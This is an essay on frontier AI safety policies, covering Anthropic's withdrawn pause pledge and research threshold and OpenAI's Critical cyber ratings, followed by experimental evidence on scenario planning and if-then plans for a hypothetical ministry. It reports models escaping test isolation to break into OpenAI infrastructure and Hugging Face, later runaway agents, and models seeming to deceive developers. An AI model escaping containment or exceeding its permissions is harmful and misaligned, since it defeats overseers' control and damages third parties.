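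Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since a report that admits such a risk will cause less alarm than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest promises that it could easily have added, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

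### The research threshold, nine months later

The timing is the critics' best evidence. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions of the company's share-offering documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. By 2 November, it had added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it based its claim to have met the threshold on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

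The policy allows this, because the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. A planner who cares about lead time would want such a rule, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, and the company did not tell investors which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

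It is also unclear when the company crossed the threshold. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculates that figures in the private version of the report imply a factor of 1.97, but with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, no available measurement could distinguish that from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thought a later and broader investigation made it look as though Anthropic had crossed it, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

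Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives a similar list. Much of this work did not depend on the threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company had built an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters, and judged that the system did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme.

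The old policy would probably have required much more. Anthropic had previously defined its highest research threshold as a doubling of the pace, and Karnofsky understood that threshold to require either security against state-backed theft or a pause. The comparison is imperfect because the old threshold concerned what a single model could do, while the November decision concerned the company's whole rate of progress. Anthropic might also have been slower to announce the crossing if doing so had obliged it to stop. That would support Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment, but it also suggests that the pledge was about to become burdensome.

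Anthropic then slowed down without a pledge. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" rather than to respond to a particular incident. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January. That makes January a reassessment trigger, though the reports give no standard for judging the progress.

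Anthropic may change the text of the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that before the November decision, the company was already considering another update to preserve human control over AI development. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, has promised to publish the company's own account of where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

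### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and Critical is the top rating. In the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would develop a model further only if its rating with safeguards was High or below, and deploy it only if that rating was Medium or below. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, across many well-defended systems.

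In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during tests of hacking ability. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk. That summer, OpenAI separately found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

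OpenAI acted before it had settled Astra's rating. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also expanded monitoring of its models, which added about 20 percent to computing needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the framework in the same month. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking capabilities.

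OpenAI therefore released a Critical model about a month after first suspecting it was Critical. This may be consistent with the 2024 text, because the old rule applied to the rating after safeguards. But OpenAI judged both how capable Astra was and how much the safeguards reduced the danger, while revising the rules. Outsiders can confirm that the company took costly precautions, but they can't independently tell whether those precautions were enough.

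OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in late September, after more incidents with agents out of control, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости*. This pause had little to do with ratings. The company resumed training in October with stronger protection and with the models cut off from the internet. On 5 November it released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted security customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* says that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

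That is strong evidence of capability, but the line between High and Critical is still a matter of judgment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 percent on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, and OpenAI rated it High. Astra scored 42.4 percent and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5 percent, and OpenAI rated both Critical. The definition depends on words such as "many" and "well-defended", so another company could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

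### Which explanation fits the record

Vague thresholds caused trouble in every episode, so they don't explain why the responses differed. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had reached the ASL-3 threshold but applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI tightened its controls over Astra on preliminary evidence. But when Anthropic faced the same kind of uncertainty about the levels above ASL-3, it withdrew the requirement.

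Some critics think vagueness is no excuse. They argue that companies should act as if they had written if-then commitments in 2020, when a cautious person might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics therefore want companies to pause now, until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think this holds even if no model has definitely met the condition, because the point was to stop when a system looked dangerous.

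The argument's weakness is that people choose these imaginary triggers in hindsight. Someone in 2020 might also have chosen conditions that never came about, or a test that turned out to measure something harmless. But the argument is right that when a warning sign appears, people find reasons why it was never a reliable one. Without a written trigger, nobody can tell whether they would have accepted those reasons beforehand. If a developer discounts a result, others could at least ask whether it would have written that exception into its policy in advance.

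Anthropic could not specify its higher safeguards in advance either. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and it cites a RAND security report that describes the strongest standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". This difficulty partly explains why Anthropic removed the requirements, but not why companies fail to stop. OpenAI halted training in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and both did so without a list of safeguards agreed years before.

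The cost of each response fits the pattern better. Both companies accepted filters, monitoring, restricted access and delays of a few weeks. Anthropic would not accept an obligation to stop alone for as long as it took to build safeguards that might be impossible. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, filters cost 1 and an open-ended pause costs 50. By the C ÷ L rule, filters are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent, and the pause only if it is above 50 percent. If experts put that probability at 20 percent, the company should add the filters and keep working. But if a policy attaches both responses to one threshold, the company has to decide whether the model has crossed it, and will be tempted to choose the answer that costs it less.

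The evidence on how much a delay hurts a company is limited. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it doesn't support the idea that a short one is ruinous. The evidence doesn't apply to a pause of several years, which nobody has tried.

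In every episode, the company that would bear the burden of responding also decided whether the trigger had been reached. Since this was true in all of them, it can't by itself explain why companies acted in some cases and withdrew in others. It does explain how that burden affects the outcome, because a company under the kind of pressure Karnofsky felt from inside can change its finding, its safeguards or the text. METR's review gives some reassurance about Anthropic's findings, because an outside group with access to private data came close to the company's view of July. But METR saw the data at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could redact what METR published.

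The ministry's plan avoids part of this problem because the ministry's own team counts the AI-led projects at the developers. The plan could still repeat the mistake of tying a very expensive response to an uncertain measurement. The minister would have less reason to dispute the count if a low threshold triggered preparation and a higher one triggered the full licensing regime.

### What the new laws change

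Governments have begun to require safety frameworks. Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These rules also make a covered developer's reports easier to compare with its competitors' reports, since Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information that regulators in California and the EU expect.

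However, a duty to publish a framework lets the developer choose its own thresholds and responses, and it may keep its commitments modest. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its scaling policy, which has more ambitious goals, remains voluntary. Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. This is a serious gap because the damage to Hugging Face came from models being tested internally.

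Both companies now want governments to do more. OpenAI proposes common transparency rules first, and then a slower pace through agreement among companies and government intervention. Amodei's November essay goes further and calls for laws that block the training or deployment of models beyond certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. These laws would resemble the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, but would also bind its competitors. A company gives up little by asking for future laws, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic should already have been pressing harder for regulation.

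A law of that kind would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, at least among the companies it covered, and would let someone other than the developer judge the result. But it would not make the thresholds clearer. A regulator who received an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would still have to decide whether to halt a company's training run, and the company's lawyers could cite the range of 1.3 to 3 to dispute the decision.

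## Learning from scenarios: what the experiments show

A regulator judging a reading just below a limit needs to understand what danger the limit was meant to prevent and whether that danger could already exist. Advocates of scenarios claim that people who have considered several futures understand their situation better than people given a single answer.

For that claim to be true, readers have to understand the causes behind each scenario, not just remember the plot. They also have to become less fixed on the future they expected, and to apply what they learned to cases that no scenario described, such as the largest developer moving its research to a neighbouring country.

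A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give half of a group of officials the one-paragraph memo and the other half the full table, then ask everyone why the plan made sense, when it would stop making sense, and what to do about the developer's move. The main experiments on scenarios measured other things, mostly people's confidence, predictions and choices.

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI strategy largely because AI forecasts have been unreliable, but someone could read five scenarios and learn nothing from them.

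### Whether scenarios loosen a fixed expectation

Much of the support for scenario planning in business comes from success stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at UPS to invest in retail locations. The same article calls the empirical evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgment "almost nonexistent".

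In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment, all with students as participants. They also found a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may be more likely to use it.

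Two of the three experiments measured confidence, and they gave opposite results. Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, published one of them in 1993. MBA students chose a strategic issue and forecast quantities such as market share or profit margin, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. However, the experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges after any second look at the problem.

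Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment did use a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast social trends five decades ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

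The third experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. A minister shows this bias if she approves a test that passes 90 percent of safe models but rejects one that wrongly blocks 10 percent of them. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated this quality themselves. The framing result is evidence of clearer thinking, but the ratings might only show that students felt better about a decision after a more elaborate procedure.

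Phadnis and colleagues then studied people who make such decisions for a living, in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, planners and other specialists judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They answered a questionnaire beforehand, worked through one scenario in a small group, and answered it again. After lunch they heard how the other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios, then answered it a final time.

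The experts' overall confidence hardly changed. At an ocean port, where they judged 15 investments, it averaged 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. But they changed 198 of their 285 judgments, revising either the recommendation or how sure they were of it. Average confidence can stay the same when people become surer of some judgments and less sure of others. Learning should produce roughly this pattern, but so would random inconsistency, and without a control group nobody can say how many answers would have changed without the workshop.

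The direction of the changes is more informative, because it mostly matched the group's verdict. After working through a single scenario, experts revised 62 judgments of investments their group had found useful in that scenario, 39 of them favourably, and 70 judgments of investments the group had found wasteful, 48 of them unfavourably. Inconsistency alone would not produce this pattern. However, the group's verdict came from the experts' own votes that day. An expert who came to like a rail line during the discussion would probably both vote for it and rate it more highly on the questionnaire, so the study partly measured the same opinion twice.

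Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only about 36 percent of their judgments after one scenario, compared with 71 percent overall at the port. Some of them may have been right to be certain, but the result is discouraging for advisers who hope a scenario will shake a minister's firmest belief.

The result most relevant to conditional advice comes from the workshop at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, in 65 percent of cases. After considering several scenarios, they chose it in 50 percent. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. The experts had spent part of the day separating investments that were useful in every scenario from those whose value depended on the scenario, so they may have picked up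 the organisers' preference for flexibility. Flexibility also has disadvantages, and the study did not test whether the experts had become better at judging when it is worth them.

### When more branches make forecasts worse

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and are more willing to change their minds. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, foxes predicted better. When events surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with only 19 percent for hedgehogs.

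This seems to support considering several futures. Tetlock also tested the idea more directly, because consultants were selling scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, urging clients "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" (Tetlock, quoted in Econlib, 2006). In one exercise, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into more detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. Their probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

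The ministry's advisers could make the same mistake. Suppose they first give rapid progress a probability of 0.2, then write a separate scenario for each kind of organisation that might automate AI research first: the largest domestic developer, a domestic rival, a foreign company, or outsiders using a downloaded model. Only one can be first, so the four probabilities should add up to 0.2. But each scenario is plausible by itself, so the advisers give each one 0.1, for a total of 0.4.

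| | Direct estimate | After splitting rapid progress into four stories | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Steady progress | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Rapid progress | 0.20 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The usual remedy, dividing every probability by the total, makes the numbers add up to 1 but leaves rapid progress at 0.33, above the ministry's threshold of 0.25. The minister would build the licensing regime because her advisers had written more stories about one future than about the others. If they had instead split steady progress into four stories and given each 0.2, rapid progress would have fallen to 0.15 after rescaling.

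A total above 1 proves that some of the numbers are wrong, but the detailed estimates may still be better than the original one. Perhaps the advisers had forgotten about downloaded models when they chose 0.2. Tetlock could check which forecasts were better by comparing them with what happened. The foxes already considered several possibilities, and their rescaled forecasts were less accurate than their simple ones and no better than the hedgehogs'. The hedgehogs most needed to consider other possibilities, but according to Collins, the exercise didn't make them more open-minded.

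Schoemaker thought this mechanism could be useful. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than the general event that includes it, although it can't be. They also tend to neglect extreme outcomes. In his view, scenarios use the first error to counteract the second. That would help someone who gives rapid progress a probability of 0.02 when it should be 0.2. Someone whose estimate is already right will end up too high, as the foxes seem to have done. But if this explanation were right, hedgehogs should have benefited, and in Tetlock's exercise they did not.

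The simplest reply is to make sure the probabilities add up to 1 while people estimate them. The advisers can fix the total for rapid progress at 0.2 and divide it among the four stories. If a story persuades them that 0.2 was too low, they have to say which other future has become less likely, and why. Leaving out probabilities, as the UK Government Office for Science does, also prevents totals above 1, but it doesn't prevent the underlying error. A minister who has read four vivid stories about rapid progress may still come to expect it, and no total would reveal the mistake.

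Tetlock later helped run a much larger trial in which people learned to avoid this error. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities, use decision trees and check that their probabilities added up to no more than 1. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

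The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The table gives average scores in the first year for people who worked alone or in teams, on questions open for at least a month.

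| Forecasts made | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, forecasters given scenario training did better than those given none (p < 0.001), and those given probability training did better than those given scenario training (p = 0.026). This is the best evidence that learning from scenarios carries over to new cases, since one short lesson improved forecasts on dozens of questions over several months. But the lesson combined imagining futures with rules for consistent probabilities, and the trial can't show which part helped. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability training. If the ministry wants its advisers to forecast better,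 it should probably use only that training too. Most of the questions closed within months, though, so the trial is weaker evidence about understanding a strategy whose results may take years to appear.

Reading scenarios can also make people worse at using data. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of weekly sales for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The expected demand was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed this by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by about 24. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were just as overconfident as those without.

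Goodwin and colleagues think the students focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. After a good week, the optimistic scenario seemed to be coming true, so the students discounted the pessimistic one and read too much into a random rise. The ministry could easily make the same mistake with its quarterly counts. If the number of AI-led projects rises from 40 to 48 by chance, a minister who has just read about rapid progress could easily attribute the rise to it.

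*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications* reports two other experiments, in which people made more extreme forecasts for a best or worst case when they had also seen its opposite. A minister who reads scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress together may therefore exaggerate how much they differ.

The sales experiment tested scenarios under unfavorable conditions. Demand varied randomly around a fixed level, so the stories contained nothing useful about the following week, and the right response was to ignore them. A scenario about AI, by contrast, may draw attention to a real cause that past data don't show, such as research moving abroad. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about how people combine stories with noisy readings, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can learn causes from stories.

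### Reading scenarios and building them

People in these experiments used scenarios in very different ways. The business students read two short texts. The transport experts received scenarios that researchers had written, but spent hours discussing the implications. The forecasters learned to invent their own. None of the studies randomly assigned some people to read a set of scenarios and others to build it, so the evidence on whether reading or building teaches more is indirect.

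Pierre Wack's experience at Shell suggests that reading scenarios is often not enough. The first scenarios his team wrote in the early 1970s set out obvious uncertainties, such as whether the oil price would be high or low. Managers could accept these without changing any of their beliefs, and they found little to act on. For the next set, the team started from the managers' assumption that oil supplies would keep growing to meet demand, and showed them that this could happen only if several unlikely conditions held together. For instance, producing countries would have to keep pumping more oil even when they had no good use for the extra money.

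Wack concluded that scenarios affect decisions only if they change a manager's own picture of how the world works. This is plausible, but he was a planner describing his own success. Managers may have paid more attention to the later scenarios because they were better written, or because the oil market was already becoming tense. The managers also read the scenarios rather than building them. If Wack is right, people can learn from reading scenarios that address their assumptions, though scenarios built around the wrong uncertainties may teach very little to anyone.

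A recent version of his method starts with the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy implicitly assumes. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes its use at two companies. At Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, specialists from across the business spent a day with cards that stated opposite claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would displace workers. They worked out chains of events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. A language model then turned the results into narratives, and executives watched three-minute videos based on them.

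The specialists had to decide what would cause what, while the executives who would choose the strategy watched the finished videos. Ramirez and colleagues report that the videos helped executives grasp the nuances and reduced the risk of misinterpretation, but do not report asking them to explain the scenarios or apply them to a new problem. Two of the four authors also work at the companies in the article. The executives' approval shows that they liked the videos and perhaps that the discussion went well, but they might have understood just as much from a page of text.

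At the other company, the Finnish food maker Fazer, the change was more specific. Managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. The scenario made them consider what would happen to their crops and suppliers if those efforts failed. This is close to the learning that advocates have in mind, because it adds a cause that the old strategy had left out. *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) lists changes in managers' mental models, or their ideas of what causes what, among the benefits that people attribute to scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues suggested that future research record these models before and after an exercise.

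Reported confidence is a particularly poor substitute for that measurement. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied teams that pitch projects with best-case and worst-case estimates of cash flow. When the two estimates were close, decision-makers had more confidence in the team's expertise and were more likely to choose an ambitious project. The ministry's advisers could likewise win the minister's trust by leaving out the futures that would worry her most.

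Building scenarios has its own risks. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker reports that when he asked people for reasons why an extreme outcome might happen, their estimated ranges sometimes narrowed. They apparently found their own reasons hard to believe and concluded that the outcome was unlikely. A minister who can think of only a weak route to rapid AI progress may feel reassured, even though a specialist could have given her a better one.

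### What RAND's AGI exercises measured

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants led by a simulated national security adviser discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president of the United States. RAND also designs each crisis to be a signpost of transformative AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots".

In the first turn, participants learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Participants therefore have to judge two claims they can't easily check. The company resembles a developer reporting to the ministry that AI now leads half its research, except that the company also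 wants government support.

The discussions showed which beliefs the recommendations depended on. Participants who worried most about falling behind China favoured hindering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Recommendations also depended on how much time people thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow.

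That can help anyone planning AI policy see, for instance, that officials who appear to disagree about export controls may really disagree about whether being first matters. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage of being first would last, which is a robust action in the ministry's sense. But Predd and colleagues present these points as themes of discussion. Their summary reports no test of what participants understood before and after, and no comparison with people who read a briefing instead, so the discussion may not have changed the beliefs that shaped participants' recommendations.

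The exercise also puts everyone in the same future, whereas a set of scenarios presents several. It may teach people how a crisis could unfold without teaching them to tell that future from another, and spending an afternoon in one vivid scenario could make it seem too likely. RAND could test for both problems at little expense. Before the exercise, and again a month later, it could ask participants how likely they thought the scenario was and what evidence would make them reverse their recommendation. It could then change one fact, such as having the company's claim come from a laboratory in an allied country, and see whether participants gave better reasons for their answers than people who had only read about the exercise.

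## If-then plans: whether they keep or replace judgment

A participant in RAND's exercise who can name the evidence that would reverse her recommendation has made an if-then plan. Supporters of conditional advice say such plans keep judgment with the people who follow them, because those people, rather than their advisers, respond to events. But someone who carries out a listed instruction when a number changes may not be using judgment.

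### Two ministers

Suppose two countries face the same choice about licensing AI models. In one, the minister has a dashboard that is green while AI leads less than a third of research projects at every large developer, amber between a third and a half, and red above half. At amber, her staff draft the licensing law, and at red, they set up the licensing regime. Her advisers chose these levels carefully but did not explain their reasons to her.

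The other minister has a ten-page memo that makes one recommendation, not to build the regime. Her advisers set out the costs and savings to show that a one-in-five chance of rapid progress is slightly too low to justify building it. They also explain why they fear rapid progress and note that a licence binds only developers inside the country.

A minister who relies on a dashboard can defend her course only by saying that the light is green, while one who works from a memo can explain the argument for it.

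The dashboard minister can say exactly when the course would stop being right, and has staff who will notice when the colour changes. The memo minister has to work it out. She can calculate that the regime is worthwhile once the chance of rapid progress is above one in four, but she doesn't know what observation would raise her estimate that far, and nobody is looking for one. But the dashboard minister can't tell when the levels are out of date. If a new law doubled the time needed to set up the regime, amber and red should both start at lower shares, but the dashboard would look the same.

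Then the largest developer moves its research to a neighbouring country. The dashboard stays green because the ministry can no longer count that developer's projects, and the minister who relies on it feels reassured. The minister with the memo knows that licences don't apply abroad, so she can see that the licensing regime has become less useful while the danger remains.

The minister who received the memo understands her strategy better, but the comparison is unfair because only her advisers gave reasons. They could have left them out, and the other minister's advisers could have attached a reason to each colour. For red, they might have written that the chance of rapid progress at this level is about even, that the regime is worthwhile when that chance is above one in four, and that the regime takes a year to build.

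| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Knows when to change course, but not why | Can explain the course, knows when to change it, and can see when a level is out of date |
| Single recommendation | Knows only what to do today | Can explain the course and work out roughly when to leave it, but nobody is watching |

Readers understand a plan mainly through the reasons given for it. The conditions add a definite stopping point and someone to watch for it. A list of if-then branches without reasons therefore helps readers understand less than a single well-argued recommendation does, even though the list covers more futures.

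Knowing the reasons for a plan also helps when something happens that no branch covers. Suppose thieves steal a leading model and publish it online, while the share of AI-led projects hasn't changed. A minister who knows what a permit is for can see that requiring one won't bring back the copies. Her advisers could add a branch for anything unexpected, such as calling a meeting, but that only works if somebody recognises the event as unexpected, and staff whose job is to watch a colour may not.

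Two triggers can also go off together. Suppose the inspectors count 54 AI-led projects in 100 and the developer reports 25. Under the ministry's original plan, the count is high enough to start building, but the minister must also reconsider the strategy because the two figures are so far apart. If she knows the reasons behind the plan, she can see that a delay would do more harm than unneeded drafting, so her staff can start drafting while the advisers find out which figure is right. The advisers could instead rank the triggers beforehand, but ten triggers make 45 possible pairs.

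All this assumes that a minister who knows the reasons for a plan will think about them when its trigger is met. Psychologists have studied what people with if-then plans do at that moment.

### A cue that starts the response

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal ("I intend to reach Z") from an implementation intention, which is a plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". Someone who makes such a plan notices the situation more easily because it is already on her mind. The response also becomes more automatic, meaning it starts sooner, takes less effort and may need no conscious decision.

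If-then plans help people do what they meant to do. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that these plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74 percent of the comparison group.

Most of that research concerns starting something or keeping at it. When a trigger is met, a minister may have to abandon a policy she has publicly defended, which is harder. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, tested whether if-then plans also help people abandon a course that is failing.

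In one experiment, 183 people in Hamburg were asked to take a general knowledge test and choose one of three strategies for it, such as seeing questions one at a time or three at a time. Everyone had to justify their choice in writing, because people who have defended a choice tend to stick to it. Some then repeated a goal to themselves, "I will only work with the best strategy!" Others also made a plan for what to do if they got disappointing feedback. One plan was to switch strategy, and the other was to think about how the strategy had been going.

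Halfway through the test, the researchers said they needed time to calculate a score. During the second half, some participants saw themselves winning points on nearly every screen and others on hardly any. Then everyone received a mediocre score for the first half and could switch strategy or carry on. The table shows the share who switched.

| Results since the first half | No plan | Goal only | Plan to switch | Plan to think |
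|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 39% | 39% | 58% | 70% |
| Getting better | 32% | 36% | 57% | 35% |

The goal alone made almost no difference. People who had planned to switch strategies switched at the same rate whether their recent results were good or bad. When people had planned to think, they mostly left a strategy that was getting worse and mostly kept one that was improving.

The plan to switch therefore overcame people's reluctance to give up by making them ignore later evidence, and whether that helped depended on how good the evidence was. The minister should have such a plan if she would otherwise explain away a bad reading because one recent figure looks better. But if that figure really does show that the danger has passed, the plan makes her build a regime she doesn't need.

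In an earlier pilot study, people with a plan to switch left an ineffective strategy more often than others, but they were no more dissatisfied with it. This result is more worrying for strategic understanding, because a minister could likewise follow her triggers perfectly without learning why they were set.

Henderson and colleagues then tested the plans under time pressure. They asked 48 people in New York to imagine commuting to a new job, choose a means of travel and justify it to their boss. The imaginary journeys started badly and got worse, and the boss complained. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change their means of travel, and half had only 5.5 seconds to answer.

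| | Plenty of time | 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to switch | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Plan to think | 4.58 | 4.08 |

With plenty of time, a plan to switch and a plan to think worked equally well. Under pressure, only people with a plan to switch became much more willing to change. This is a problem for reassessment triggers, since a minister is likely to reach one in the middle of a crisis. The result also supports making construction the default unless the minister objects in writing, because construction then goes ahead even if she has no time to think.

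These experiments were small, with 22 to 24 people in each group in Hamburg and 12 in New York. In Hamburg, the feedback was false and the strategies did not affect the score, so no choice was right or wrong. The results show which evidence people responded to, but not whether they decided better. A minister also acts through officials over several months, so the automatic part of an if-then plan applies mainly to her own reaction when the reading arrives.

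Even a completely automatic response can reflect a judgment somebody made when planning it. If the minister argued with her advisers over whether red should start at a third or a half, that judgment is partly hers. If she only approved their table, she is carrying out their judgment, just as she would with a single recommendation.

### Evidence without an answer

Researchers who design AI decision support have similarly argued about who does the judging. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most AI decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller thinks people tend to either ignore them or follow them even when they are wrong.

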